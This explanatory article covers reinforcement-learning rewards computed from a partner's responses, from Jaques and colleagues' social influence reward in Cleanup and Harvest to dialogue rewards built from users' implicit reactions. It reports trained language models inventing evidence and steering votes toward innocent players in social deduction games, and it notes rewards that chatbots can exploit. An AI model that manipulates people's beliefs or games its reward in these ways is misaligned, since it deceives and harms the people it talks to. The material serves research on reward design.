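# Intrinsic rewards defined by the responses of a conversation partner or other agents

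## What makes a reward intrinsic, and how a response can supply it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In most applications the reward comes from outside the agent, such as points in a game or a human rater's score for a chatbot's answer. An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes itself from what it observes. The best-known example is curiosity, in which the agent earns reward for encountering something it failed to predict.

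An agent can observe other people and other agents. A game-playing program sees what the other players do next, and a chatbot sees what the user writes back. Researchers have based rewards on such responses, first for small multi-player games and more recently for language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. They disagree about which aspects of a response to reward.

### The reinforcement learning loop

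Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard set-up as a loop. At each time step $t$, the agent observes the state $s_t$ of its environment and chooses an action $a_t$, which influences the next state, $s_{t+1}$. A component that Barto calls the critic turns what happened into a reward $r_t$. The agent's policy, usually written $\pi$, is the rule it uses to choose actions. In current systems the policy is a neural network that typically gives every possible action a probability instead of naming a single one.

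The agent's objective is a high return, meaning the sum of all the reward still to come. Most algorithms discount that sum:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. Because the return includes future rewards, an agent can learn to accept a poor reward now for a better one later. Learning becomes hard when rewards are rare. If the only non-zero reward comes at the end of a long sequence, the algorithm has to determine which of many actions led to it.

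The theory takes the reward function as given. The function can be any rule that turns states and actions into a bounded number, so the same learning algorithm runs equally well on a game score and on a number extracted from someone's reply.

### A conversation in the same terms

A user asks a chatbot for a formal email, but the chatbot writes a chatty one. The user answers, "Too casual. Make it formal."

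Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, set out how such an exchange fits the loop. The state is the conversation so far, and the action is the chatbot's next message. The next state contains the old state, then the new message, then whatever the user says in return. Writing $o_t$ for the reply gives

$$s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t, o_t).$$

In the email exchange, $s_t$ is the request, $a_t$ is the chatty draft, $o_t$ is the complaint, and $s_{t+1}$ is all three together. The policy is the language model. The user is part of the environment because the user's choice of words determines which state follows the draft. In a game between two programs, $o_t$ is the partner's next move.

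A chatbot that can use tools may look up a booking and check a policy document before replying to the user. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats everything between two user messages as one unit. All response-based rewards depend on the paper's observation that the user's next message is both context for the chatbot's next decision and evidence about its previous one. Training that scores only the finished task gives the same credit to a useful question, a blunder and the later repair of the blunder. The user's replies can help distinguish these because each arrives straight after the message that prompted it, though Zhao and colleagues caution that the latest message may not be the only cause of a reaction.

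A user who replies "Too casual. Make it formal." is giving implicit feedback, because they express dissatisfaction without giving a rating. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, point out that follow-up messages often reveal a wrong answer, a broken instruction or a mismatch with the user's taste, and that developers typically discard this information. However, some users leave without replying. Of the roughly 20,000 real conversations the researchers used, around 6,000 consisted of one prompt and one answer, with no reply to learn from.

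Nobody knows in advance which reply a message will draw. Some response-based learning signals therefore compare whole probability distributions, and the usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It measures how far one distribution is from another. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes $x$,

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

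The formula takes the logarithm of the ratio between each outcome's two probabilities, then averages these logarithms, weighting each by $P$. Suppose that a user who gets the chatty draft complains with probability 0.8 and accepts it with probability 0.2, while for a formal draft the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the first distribution from the second is $0.8 \ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 \ln(0.2/0.9)$, or about 1.36. Swapping the two distributions gives about 1.15, so the order matters. The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and is never negative. It doesn't account for how good or bad an outcome is, so it would still be 1.36 if the words "complain" and "accept" were swapped.

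### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" come from psychology. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, repeat a standard example: a student who does mathematics homework out of interest is intrinsically motivated, while a classmate who does it for the grade is extrinsically motivated. Computer scientists use the terms with a different meaning. According to *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022), extrinsic reward reaches the agent as part of what it observes, whereas intrinsic reward is defined as part of the agent's learning algorithm.

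*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) describes an intrinsic reward for games in which points are very sparse. The agent predicts the consequence of its own action and receives the prediction error as reward. In tests on *Super Mario Bros.* and VizDoom, a three-dimensional shooting game, the curious agent needed far fewer interactions to reach the goal when points were sparse. It explored more efficiently even when the game gave no points.

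An agent rewarded for prediction error will keep watching a television that shows random static, because it can never learn to predict the next picture and its error stays high. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) traces how researchers answered this "noisy TV problem" by rewarding learning progress, the rate at which the error falls. A user who typed at random would likewise keep surprising a chatbot without teaching it anything.

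Some intrinsic rewards for language models do not involve the partner. *CDE* (2025) gives a model a bonus for producing text that the model itself finds surprising, and caps the bonus at a fraction of the original reward because an uncapped one could favour strange, low-quality answers. Amayuelas and colleagues object to calling this "curiosity". They argue that a curious agent has to predict how its environment responds to its actions, and that measuring the agent's surprise at its own output is no substitute. The distinction is useful whether or not one accepts the label, because the *CDE* bonus is the same however the user responds.

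Designers rarely use an intrinsic reward alone. The main approach, as Aubret and colleagues describe it, is a weighted sum,

$$r = \alpha\, r_{int} + \beta\, r_{ext},$$

in which either weight may be zero. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a variant with a single coefficient between 0 and 1 that balances the two.

### Hewson's decomposition

Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, writes the sum out for a conversation. The paper is a short proposal without experiments, and its larger aim is a model that seeks the good of its partner. Its formula for the reward is useful well beyond that aim:

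$$R^j(a_t^j \mid s_t^j) = \mathrm{RLHF}(a_t^j \mid s_t^j) + \mathrm{IRF}\big(M^i(a_t^j + s_t^j) \mid s_t^j\big).$$

The superscript $j$ marks the model in training, and $i$ marks the partner, which Hewson calls the target. $R^j$ is the model's total reward, $s_t^j$ is the conversation so far, and $a_t^j$ is the message the model sends. The vertical bar means "given".

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the common method of training a chatbot on people's judgements of its answers. Here, "RLHF" means the extrinsic term, the score that this method assigns to the message.

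In the intrinsic term, the plus sign in $a_t^j + s_t^j$ attaches the new message to the conversation. $M^i$ represents the partner as a function from a conversation to the next message, so $M^i(a_t^j + s_t^j)$ is the partner's reply. The intrinsic reward function, IRF, turns that reply into a number. In the email exchange, the first term scores the chatty draft and the second scores the reply, "Too casual. Make it formal."

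Hewson also distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic rewards by how the reward relates to the environment's feedback. An extrinsic reward is usually the feedback itself, while an intrinsic reward is calculated from the feedback, on the agent's side.

The formula contains no weights, so which of the two scores dominates depends on their relative size. A designer has to choose the function IRF, and most of the disagreement among researchers is about that choice. $M^i$ is also a problem when the partner is human, because nobody can evaluate a person like a function on several drafts, and each message gets at most one reply.

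### Where the line blurs

When a user presses a thumbs-up button and the system records a 1, the reward is extrinsic by Hewson's criterion, because the user supplied the score directly. If the same user types "Too casual" and a program interprets the words as disapproval and records a −1, the reward is intrinsic, because the program computed it. The same person could express the same opinion of an email either way.

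Both terms of Hewson's sum are computed, even the RLHF term, which might seem to come directly from people. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes the usual method. People first compare pairs of answers. Engineers then fine-tune a language model on those comparisons to produce a reward model, which can score any text. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores each new message. The two terms still differ in their inputs, since the RLHF term depends on the message and the conversation before it, while the intrinsic term depends on the reply.

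Whether a reward is intrinsic does not depend on whether it arises inside or outside the agent. Barto points out that in an animal all reward signals arise inside the organism, including those set off by a pat on the head or a word of praise. Aubret and colleagues class hunger as internal but extrinsic, because the animal looks for food to meet a need, not for the pleasure of looking. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) note in a footnote to *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that "intrinsic" is not a synonym of "internal", and that other people can be intrinsically motivating. The boundary looks even more arbitrary in software. In *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a judge model on a separate server reads the user's reply and scores the chatbot's previous message, and moving the judge onto the chatbot's own machine would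 not change the reward.

Aubret and colleagues use a stricter test from Oudeyer and Kaplan. An activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest comes mainly from comparing pieces of information, whatever they mean. Prediction error passes because an agent can compute it for any observation. A KL divergence between two distributions of replies also passes. A sentiment score fails because it depends on knowing that "too casual" is a criticism. By this test, researchers can compute both intrinsic and non-intrinsic rewards from the same reply.

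Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, treat the difference between extrinsic and intrinsic rewards as one of degree. They simulated evolution with agents living on a six-by-six grid with two boxes that can hold food. An agent's fitness was the amount of food it ate in its lifetime, and the researchers tested 54,000 reward functions to find those that led to the most eating. Barto concludes from this line of work that a reward function can do better by also rewarding behaviour with no immediate payoff, such as exploration and play. Rewards then fall along a continuum, from extrinsic ones with a short, direct link to what finally counts to intrinsic ones with a long, uncertain link.

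The continuum applies fairly well to chatbots if user satisfaction takes the place of food. A thumbs-up is close to satisfaction, a reading of the user's tone is further from it, and a measure of how much the reply differed from what it might have been is much further still. Distance matters because the reward can diverge from the user's interest at each extra step.

Hewson's criterion is the loosest of these and the only one broad enough to cover all the ways researchers now learn from replies. It also brings out a practical difference between users who choose the score by pressing a button and users who write a reply, which the designer has decided beforehand how to score. Users who write replies may not know that their replies are being scored.

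### Five questions about one reply

Designers have put at least five different questions to a reply like "Too casual. Make it formal."

- Did the message change the partner's behaviour? This is the question behind the social influence reward of Jaques and colleagues, and a message that provokes an unusual complaint can score as highly as one that earns unusual thanks.
- Was it a good reaction? The judge model of Wang and colleagues votes +1, −1 or 0, and a complaint like this one would most naturally get −1.
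- What did the reply reveal about the partner? Wan and colleagues reward a chatbot for a better estimate of what kind of person the user is, and here the gain is probably small, since the user had asked for a formal email in the first place.
- Did the partner gain? Hewson's proposal turns on the user's own reward, which the system has to estimate, and a user who must ask twice has presumably lost a little time.
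- How should the message have been different? Kleine Buening and colleagues show the model the complaint and recompute how probable each word of the chatty draft now is, so that training can make the casual phrases less likely.

Each of the first four questions leads to a single score for the whole message, and for this reply the scores may differ in sign. The fifth leads to a separate adjustment for each piece of the text, based on the instruction "Make it formal," the half of the reply that a single score discards.

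## Rewarding an agent for changing what others do

An agent can earn a reward for changing its partner's behaviour without anyone judging whether the change was good. In a paper posted in 2018 and published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019, Jaques and colleagues designed such a reward for several agents sharing a game. Each agent learns only from its own points, so none has a reason to do the unrewarding work, and the group does badly. They argue that these agents can learn to coordinate if each gets a bonus for affecting what the others do next. To compute the bonus, an agent has to observe the others' actions but not their points.

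### Cleanup and Harvest

The researchers used two games in which five agents move around a grid and earn a point for each apple they collect. Each agent sees only the part of the grid around it. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent cleans a river. An agent can't collect apples while it is cleaning, but the others can eat the apples this produces. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, and if the agents strip a patch too quickly, it does not recover. In both games, agents can also fire a beam that takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target.

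Researchers call such games sequential social dilemmas. An agent gains in the short run by leaving the cleaning or restraint to others, but all five would get more reward if everyone cooperated. Cleaning a river takes many moves and brings rewards only later, whereas a player in the classic prisoner's dilemma cooperates or defects with a single choice.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) had already raised scores in these games by penalising an agent whose earnings differ too much from the rest of the group's. In Cleanup, the penalty for earning more than others helped, but the penalty for earning less did not. Other researchers rewarded agents directly for the points other agents earn. Jaques and colleagues tried this too, adding 0.85 times everyone else's points to each agent's own, the weight that worked best. The group's total rose in both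 games, but individual scores became very unequal. In Cleanup, they found no solution with a total above 20 in which all five agents finished above zero.

Both methods need access to every agent's points. This is easy for a laboratory that runs all the agents but much harder when different owners train them separately, and a human partner has no points to read. Some older rewards relied instead on hand-written rules, such as a punishment for eating more than a fair share of the food. A designer has to write new rules for each new game.

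### Computing the influence reward

Suppose an agent has just taken an action $a$ and its partner will now choose an action $b$. Let $s$ be everything the partner can see and remember at that moment. The calculation starts from $p(b \mid a, s)$, the partner's action probabilities given what the agent actually did.

The agent then considers counterfactual actions, meaning actions that it could have taken but did not. Each possible action $\tilde a$ would have led to its own set of probabilities for the partner's response. The agent averages these sets, weighting each action by how likely it was to take it:

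$$p(b \mid s) = \sum_{\tilde a} p(b \mid \tilde a, s)\, p(\tilde a \mid s).$$

The sum runs over all the agent's possible actions, including the one it took. Jaques and colleagues describe the result as the partner's policy if it did not take the agent into account. The social influence reward $c$ is the KL divergence of the partner's actual probabilities from this average:

$$c = D_{KL}\big(p(b \mid a, s) \,\|\, p(b \mid s)\big).$$

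With several partners, the agent's bonus is the sum of the divergences. Its total reward is a weighted sum of this bonus and its game points. The state $s$ must include the partner's memory as well as its view, because otherwise an earlier event that affected both agents could look like influence.

Take an agent that turns on a lamp or leaves it off with equal probability. If the lamp is on, the partner goes left with probability 0.9, and if it is off, with probability 0.1. The average is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. When the agent turns on the lamp, it earns

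$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats},$$

where the nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. By symmetry, leaving the lamp off also earns 0.37. If the partner ignored the lamp, the two distributions would be equal and the reward would be zero. If it followed the lamp perfectly, the reward would be $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

The reward also depends on how often the agent takes each action. If the agent turns on the lamp nine times in ten, the average becomes 0.82. Turning it on then earns only 0.025, while leaving it off earns 1.24, because the partner's response to the rare action is further from the partner's usual behaviour. Over many rounds, the agent would earn about 0.15 per round. Under this definition, an agent that always does the same thing has no influence, no matter how much the others rely on it.

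The average reward over many rounds equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, a standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Its definition is

$$I(A;B \mid s) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b \mid s) \log \frac{p(a,b \mid s)}{p(a \mid s)\,p(b \mid s)}.$$

The joint probability $p(a,b \mid s)$ is the product of $p(a \mid s)$ and $p(b \mid a,s)$. After this substitution, $p(a \mid s)$ cancels inside the logarithm, which leaves

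$$I(A;B \mid s) = \sum_a p(a \mid s)\, D_{KL}\big(p(b \mid a,s) \,\|\, p(b \mid s)\big).$$

This is the average influence reward across actions, weighted by how often the agent takes each one. Jaques and colleagues expected agents with high mutual information between their actions to coordinate better. They call the reward a social form of empowerment, which measures how much control an agent has over its own future states. They trained agents on the reward for the single action taken instead of the average, because an agent can then learn more easily which of its actions had an effect. They also tried other ways of comparing the two distributions, which made little difference.

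### Three experiments

The agents learned from images of the game with A3C, then a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Jaques and colleagues searched for the best training settings, such as the learning rate, for each kind of agent, then trained each kind five times with different random seeds. They compared collective reward, the total game points of all five agents.

The first experiment tested the basic reward. The agents with the bonus, which the paper calls influencers, took the partner's action probabilities directly from the partner's neural network. They also moved first, so influence within a step ran only from them to the others. One comparison group was plain A3C agents, and another could see every agent's actions, even beyond its normal field of view, but earned no bonus. The extra information helped, but teams with influencers eventually scored significantly higher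 in both games. The best Cleanup team had one influencer, and the best Harvest team had three.

A video of a Cleanup team shows how its one influencer gained influence. The other agents wandered while they waited for apples to grow, but the influencer stood still and moved only to fetch an apple. A partner that couldn't see the apple patch could therefore tell whether apples had appeared by whether the influencer was moving. In one recorded moment, the influencer heads for an apple outside a partner's view, and the partner's action probabilities shift. Nobody had programmed this signal, which Jaques and colleagues compare to the waggle dance of bees. They report a similar effect in Harvest.

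In the second experiment, agents could also send each other messages. At each step, each agent sent one symbol from a small set, and the others received it at the next step. The symbols had no built-in meaning, and sending them did not directly change anyone's game points. Game theorists call this cheap talk, and earlier studies had found that self-interested agents do not learn to use it. Jaques and colleagues gave each agent one policy for moves, which learned only from game points, and another for symbols, which also learned from the influence bonus. Agents with the bonus learned faster, and for most of the training they scored higher than agents whose symbol policy learned only from game points. In Cleanup, the best results came when the symbol policy learned only from the influence bonus.

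An agent's influence was above its own average in fewer than 10% of steps. In those steps, its symbol carried a good deal of information about a listener's next action, while symbols from agents without the bonus carried almost none.

The researchers also measured the correlation between how strongly messages influenced an agent and how many points that agent earned, across 100 combinations of settings and seeds. It was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest, which they take as evidence that the messages contained useful information. The Harvest correlation is modest, accounting for only about 12% of the variation in points. Both correlations could also arise if settings that produce a capable agent make it better both at responding to messages and at collecting apples.

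Both of these experiments needed central training, because the influencer's reward depended on probabilities from inside another agent's network. The third experiment removed this requirement by giving each agent a model of other agents, an extra network that predicted the others' next actions from their previous actions and from what the agent itself could see. The network learned by comparing its predictions with what the others did. To compute its reward, the agent fed counterfactual actions into the model and measured how much the predictions changed. Predictions were less accurate for agents out of sight, so an agent earned the bonus only for partners in its view. The comparison agents had the same extra network but earned no bonus, which separated the effect of the reward from that of practice at prediction. The agents with the bonus again scored higher.

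| Agents | Cleanup, final collective reward | Harvest, final collective reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

Jaques and colleagues write that influence agents beat the earlier record, set by inequity aversion. However, no single version beats it in both games. The version with a model of other agents matters most for their argument because it is the only one that doesn't need access to the other agents' networks. It clearly beats the record in Cleanup, but in Harvest it scores 588, below the record of 750. All three versions beat plain A3C in both games. The experiments therefore support the claim that agents can coordinate better without seeing each other's points, but they don't show that seeing the points has no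 value.

### Helpful and harmful influence

The agent in the lamp example would receive a reward of 0.37 whether going left took the partner to an apple or over a cliff, because a KL divergence doesn't depend on how good or bad an outcome is. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) likewise notes that agents receive the reward whether or not their influence benefits themselves or their targets.

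Jaques and colleagues built a small test game in which one agent starts inside a closed box. The other can open the box or keep eating apples, which never run out. After training, plain A3C agents never opened the box. Agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps, and their reward jumped when they did. The agent earned this reward because a free partner behaves differently from a trapped one, not because it had helped. Shutting a free partner in, had the game allowed it, would also have changed the partner's behaviour.

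The paper concedes that one agent may be able to influence another in a non-cooperative way, but argues that messages are an exception. A move can force a response, for example by blocking a path, but nothing forces a listener to act on a message. The listener's policy for moves learns only from game points, so it should learn to respond to a message only when doing so earns points. If so, a speaker can gain influence only by sending useful information.

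The argument holds only if listeners meet the same speaker often enough to find out that its messages are worthless, and can learn from the experience. Jaques and colleagues accept that their result may not apply to one-off encounters, where a speaker can lie without losing later influence. Even over many encounters, a listener that gains from nine true signals may keep responding when the tenth is false. The argument also covers only messages, while the basic reward and the version with a model of other agents both reward influence through moves.

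Collective reward is also an imperfect measure of cooperation. In some Harvest runs, one agent never learned to collect apples, and the group's total rose because fewer agents were harvesting. Jaques and colleagues excluded these runs, as earlier researchers had done. When they also multiplied the total by an index of equality, the influence agents still did best. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes a related problem in a version of Harvest where the beam temporarily removes its target from play. Agents in earlier work on that game learned to remove their rivals with the beam. The apples then lasted because fewer agents were eating them, although no agent limited its own harvest.

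A bonus also changes the incentives that made the game a dilemma. If somebody pays one player in a prisoner's dilemma enough to cooperate, that player will cooperate and the other can go on defecting. The players' total may rise even though neither has resolved the original conflict. Similarly, an influencer may give up apples to work for the group because the bonus makes up for the loss. The equality-weighted scores make an extreme version of this unlikely, but they don't rule out a milder one.

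### Attempts to repeat and extend the results

Attempts by people outside the original team to work with the same games have been inconclusive. In the GitHub thread *train_baseline might not working in cleanup environment*, joonleesky (2019) reported that plain agents in the public version of Cleanup stayed at zero points. One of the researchers behind the influence reward replied that zero is the normal score and that her own higher baseline came from an unusually extensive search over training settings. She explained that an agent that learns to clean the river tends to unlearn it, because the others eat the apples before it can reach them. The extensive search made the comparison with plain A3C fairer, but it also means that checking the experiments takes a lot of computation.

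*Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Heemskerk, 2020), a master's thesis, combined curiosity with empowerment in both games and found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards changed the outcome. It is weak evidence against the original result because it used a different learning algorithm, PPO, without tuning its settings, and PPO failed in Harvest with or without the intrinsic rewards. *Sequential Social Dilemma Games* (timf34), a copy of the public code, also reports results only for untuned PPO and lists A3C as untested.

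The two dilemmas remain hard even for much more capable agents. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) placed frontier language models in open-ended versions of Cleanup and Harvest, where each agent saw only its own rewards, and no model fully resolved either dilemma. In Cleanup, fewer and fewer agents cleaned over repeated trials. One agent wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

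Some later researchers still reward influence, but only certain kinds. In *PIMAEX* (2025), an agent rewards its peers for influencing it to discover states new to it. Others use games of discussion and voting, where the designer knows which way a vote should go.

### Training language models to change votes

In *Among Us*, crewmates carry out tasks while a hidden imposter kills them one by one. When somebody finds a body, the survivors discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject. Sarkar, Liu and Xia (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained small language models to play the crewmates. Before and after each message, the program asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for. The speaker's reward is

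$$r_t = B_t - B_{t'},$$

where $B_t$ is the sum of the probabilities that the crewmates give to the true imposter after the message, and $B_{t'}$ is the same sum before it. Unlike a KL divergence, this reward can be negative. A message that turns the others against an innocent player may influence them strongly, but the speaker loses reward for it if their belief in the true imposter falls.

Crewmates with the full training won about twice as often as crewmates that learned only from game rewards. Most of the improvement came from a separate exercise in which they learned to identify the imposter from what they had seen and heard, and the reward for speaking added relatively little. Although that reward depended on the imposter's true identity, the crewmates often invented evidence, because a convincing lie about the real imposter raised the others' suspicion of it just as a true statement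 would. Sarkar and colleagues also trained imposters on the same reward with its sign reversed, and these imposters tried to shift the blame by accusing a crewmate.

In October 2026, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues reported a larger set of experiments in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*. Training on wins and losses alone gave unstable results across six games, so they rewarded influence directly in two of the games.

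In Avalon, some players secretly belong to the opposing side, and players vote on whether to approve a proposed team. The other players, also language models, vote once without hearing from the model being trained and again after it has spoken. The model earns reward if the second vote reaches a target result, and more if votes moved towards that result. This is a simpler version of the counterfactual comparison in the influence reward, because it compares speaking only with silence and so avoids averaging over all the messages the model could have sent.

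In One Night Werewolf, the trained model plays the Minion, who knows which player is the hidden Werewolf and wins if the Werewolf's team wins. The model picks an innocent player and earns reward when the others vote for that player instead of the Werewolf. The table shows the improvements Zhang and colleagues report between the first 20 and last 20 training steps.

| Model | Avalon: vote reaches the target result | One Night Werewolf: others vote for the chosen player |
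|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | +16.3% | +28.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | +18.1% | +5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +21.3% | +11.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +12.5% | +3.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | +10.6% | +2.1% |

All the models improved at both tasks, but the Werewolf gains varied far more. When the researchers repeated the Werewolf training four times with Qwen2.5-7B, the gain ranged from 7.0% to 26.3%. Longer messages may have helped some models, but DeepSeek-7B improved in Avalon while writing shorter ones.

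The conditions behind Jaques and colleagues' argument did not hold in the Werewolf experiments, because the other players were fixed models that did not learn from their defeats. Villagers who follow the Minion's advice are more likely to lose, so by that argument, villagers able to learn should learn to ignore it. With DeepSeek-7B as the Minion, the win rate of the Werewolf's team rose by 48.0%.

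Zhang and colleagues also trained all the players on one side together. The reward combined influence, accurate beliefs about hidden roles, and useful events such as voting out a werewolf. The side's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, and from near zero to between 65% and 75% in Avalon. These figures don't isolate the effect of influence, because the reward included other signals.

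A test in the game Werewolf, without any training, suggests that influencing votes can hurt a model's team if the model moves them towards the wrong player. When the researchers prompted models on the villagers' side to plan their effect on other players, Qwen3-4B's win rate fell from 21% to 12%. It rose to 34% when the prompt also asked for explicit beliefs about who the werewolves were.

Zhang and colleagues warn that rewarding influence alone risks producing "effective but misaligned influence". They recommend also checking whether the agent understands the situation correctly and whether its influence serves an appropriate collective goal. Their measurements show that votes moved after the model spoke, but not whether good evidence, repetition or a confident tone moved them.

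## Rewarding a dialogue agent for good reactions

The social influence reward doesn't distinguish thanks from complaints, but that difference usually matters most for a chatbot. Many researchers therefore reward a dialogue agent for how well its partner reacts.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) wanted a dialogue agent "intrinsically motivated to produce positive reactions in its human conversation partner". In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, they argued that learning from button presses does not scale, because rating an answer takes extra effort. People show whether they are enjoying a conversation without being asked. They tend to laugh, write more and say thank you if they are, and become curt, complain or leave if they aren't. Natasha Jaques had proposed the social influence reward a year earlier with a different group.

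Reactions are more plentiful than ratings, but many conversations contain little that a program can recognise as feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained mainly on a subset of WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations. Other researchers had created the subset by filtering WildChat for signs such as dissatisfaction, corrections and requests for revision, which left roughly 3% of the conversations. That share would still provide a lot of feedback for a service with millions of users.

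### Rewards that ignore the reply

Some earlier rewards for open conversation scored only the agent's own words. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) wanted to stop chatbots from giving dull answers. Models trained to predict the next line of film dialogue often said "I don't know", because it fits almost any question. Two such models talking to each other could get stuck repeating "See you later".

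Li and colleagues let two copies of a model converse and rewarded each message for being easy to answer, adding something new and fitting what came before. The reward for ease of answering was

$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{8} \sum_{i=1}^{8} \frac{\log p(d_i \mid a)}{n_i}.$$

Here $a$ is the agent's message, and $d_1$ to $d_8$ are eight dull replies from a manually compiled list, such as "I have no idea". The length of reply $d_i$ is $n_i$, and $p(d_i \mid a)$ is the probability a separate language model assigns to $d_i$ as a reply to $a$. If a message makes dull replies likely, the logarithms are close to zero and the reward is small. In the total reward, this term has a weight of 0.25, novelty 0.25 and coherence 0.5.

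The trained model had longer simulated conversations. When asked its age, the earlier model answered "I'm 16", while the trained one answered "I'm 16. Why are you asking?" However, the replies in the formula are only predictions, so the agent's reward for its message would have been the same even if the partner had actually answered "I have no idea".

In *Deep RL with Hierarchical Action Exploration for Dialogue Generation*, Cho, Takahashi and colleagues (2023) say they aim to build an "intrinsically motivated" agent that captures emotional cues in human reactions. But their four rewards score the agent's own response for differing from dull phrases, expressing surprise, being long and asking a question. They trained the agent on a fixed set of written dialogues, so nobody reacted to its responses.

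Ten native English speakers found the trained agents more empathetic. For one of the four language models tested, the average empathy score rose from 0.5 to 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 2. But under the scoring guide, short responses scored lower and asking a question earned some credit. Training had directly rewarded length and questions, so the improvement may partly reflect this overlap.

### The 2019 study of implicit preferences

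Jaques and colleagues used reactions from real people. They built a website where visitors could talk to more than 40 chatbots trained on film dialogue or Reddit posts. Over several months, they collected 14,232 pairs of a user message and a chatbot response, then computed seven rewards from the stored text.

| Reward | What it measures | Weight in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Question words and question marks in the chatbot's message | 0.157 |
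| Laughter | Occurrences of "ha" in the user's reply | 0.153 |
| Words elicited | Number of words in the user's reply | 0.148 |
| Sentiment | How positive the user's reply is | 0.142 |
| Sentiment transition | Whether the most positive moment came after the most negative one | 0.142 |
| Semantic similarity | How close the user's message and the chatbot's response are in meaning | 0.138 |
| Conversation length | Number of turns, shared among the chatbot's messages | 0.120 |

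To measure sentiment, the researchers used DeepMoji, a network trained on Twitter posts to predict which of 64 emojis goes with a text. They gave happier emojis higher weights, multiplied each weight by the emoji's predicted probability, and added up the results.

The reward for conversation length was $\gamma^{N-n}N$ for message $n$ in a conversation of $N$ turns. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the discount factor used in training, the next-to-last message of a ten-turn conversation earns 5 and the one before it earns 2.5. The opening message, which may have decided whether the user stayed, earns about 0.02.

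The paper classifies every reward except the question reward as a human reaction. Semantic similarity is a doubtful case, because a chatbot can raise it by repeating the user's words. The question reward has the largest weight, although the researchers admit that a chatbot can easily exploit it. The laughter count is crude because "ha" also occurs in "what" and "that". Unless the program excluded such words, a puzzled "What was that?" would count as two laughs.

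#### Learning from stored conversations

The researchers wanted to check a chatbot before anyone talked to it, so they trained it offline, on the stored conversations alone. They used Q-learning, in which a network estimates the return that would follow from each possible action. An action was the choice of the next word from a vocabulary of 20,000. At the end of a message, the estimate also had to account for the user's reply, which came from the stored conversation.

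A chatbot trained by offline Q-learning tends to choose words whose value it has overestimated, because it prefers the word with the highest estimate and some of its 20,000 estimates will be too high by chance. An agent learning from live conversations would try an overrated word, get a poor result and correct the estimate. An offline agent never gets that result, so it can drift towards sentences that nobody would say.

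To prevent this, the researchers penalised the chatbot for moving away from the pretrained language model it started from. If $p$ is the pretrained model and $\pi$ is the chatbot's current policy, then choosing word $a$ in state $s$ is worth

$$\frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \log p(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

The constant $c$, set to 2, controls the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. The average of the two logarithms together, over the chatbot's choices, is the negative KL divergence of its policy from the pretrained model.

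Suppose that the pretrained model gives a word a probability of 0.01 and training raises it to 0.5. The penalty for choosing that word is $\ln 50$, or about 3.9, so the word has to add about 7.8 in reward to offset the penalty. Raising a probability from 0.4 to 0.5 gives a penalty of only 0.22. The chatbot can therefore shift between plausible words with little penalty, but it receives a large one for gibberish.

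#### What the raters thought

The researchers put the trained chatbots online and recruited 90 crowd workers, who provided 718 ratings. After at least three turns with a chatbot, a worker scored its quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7 each, for a maximum total of 35.

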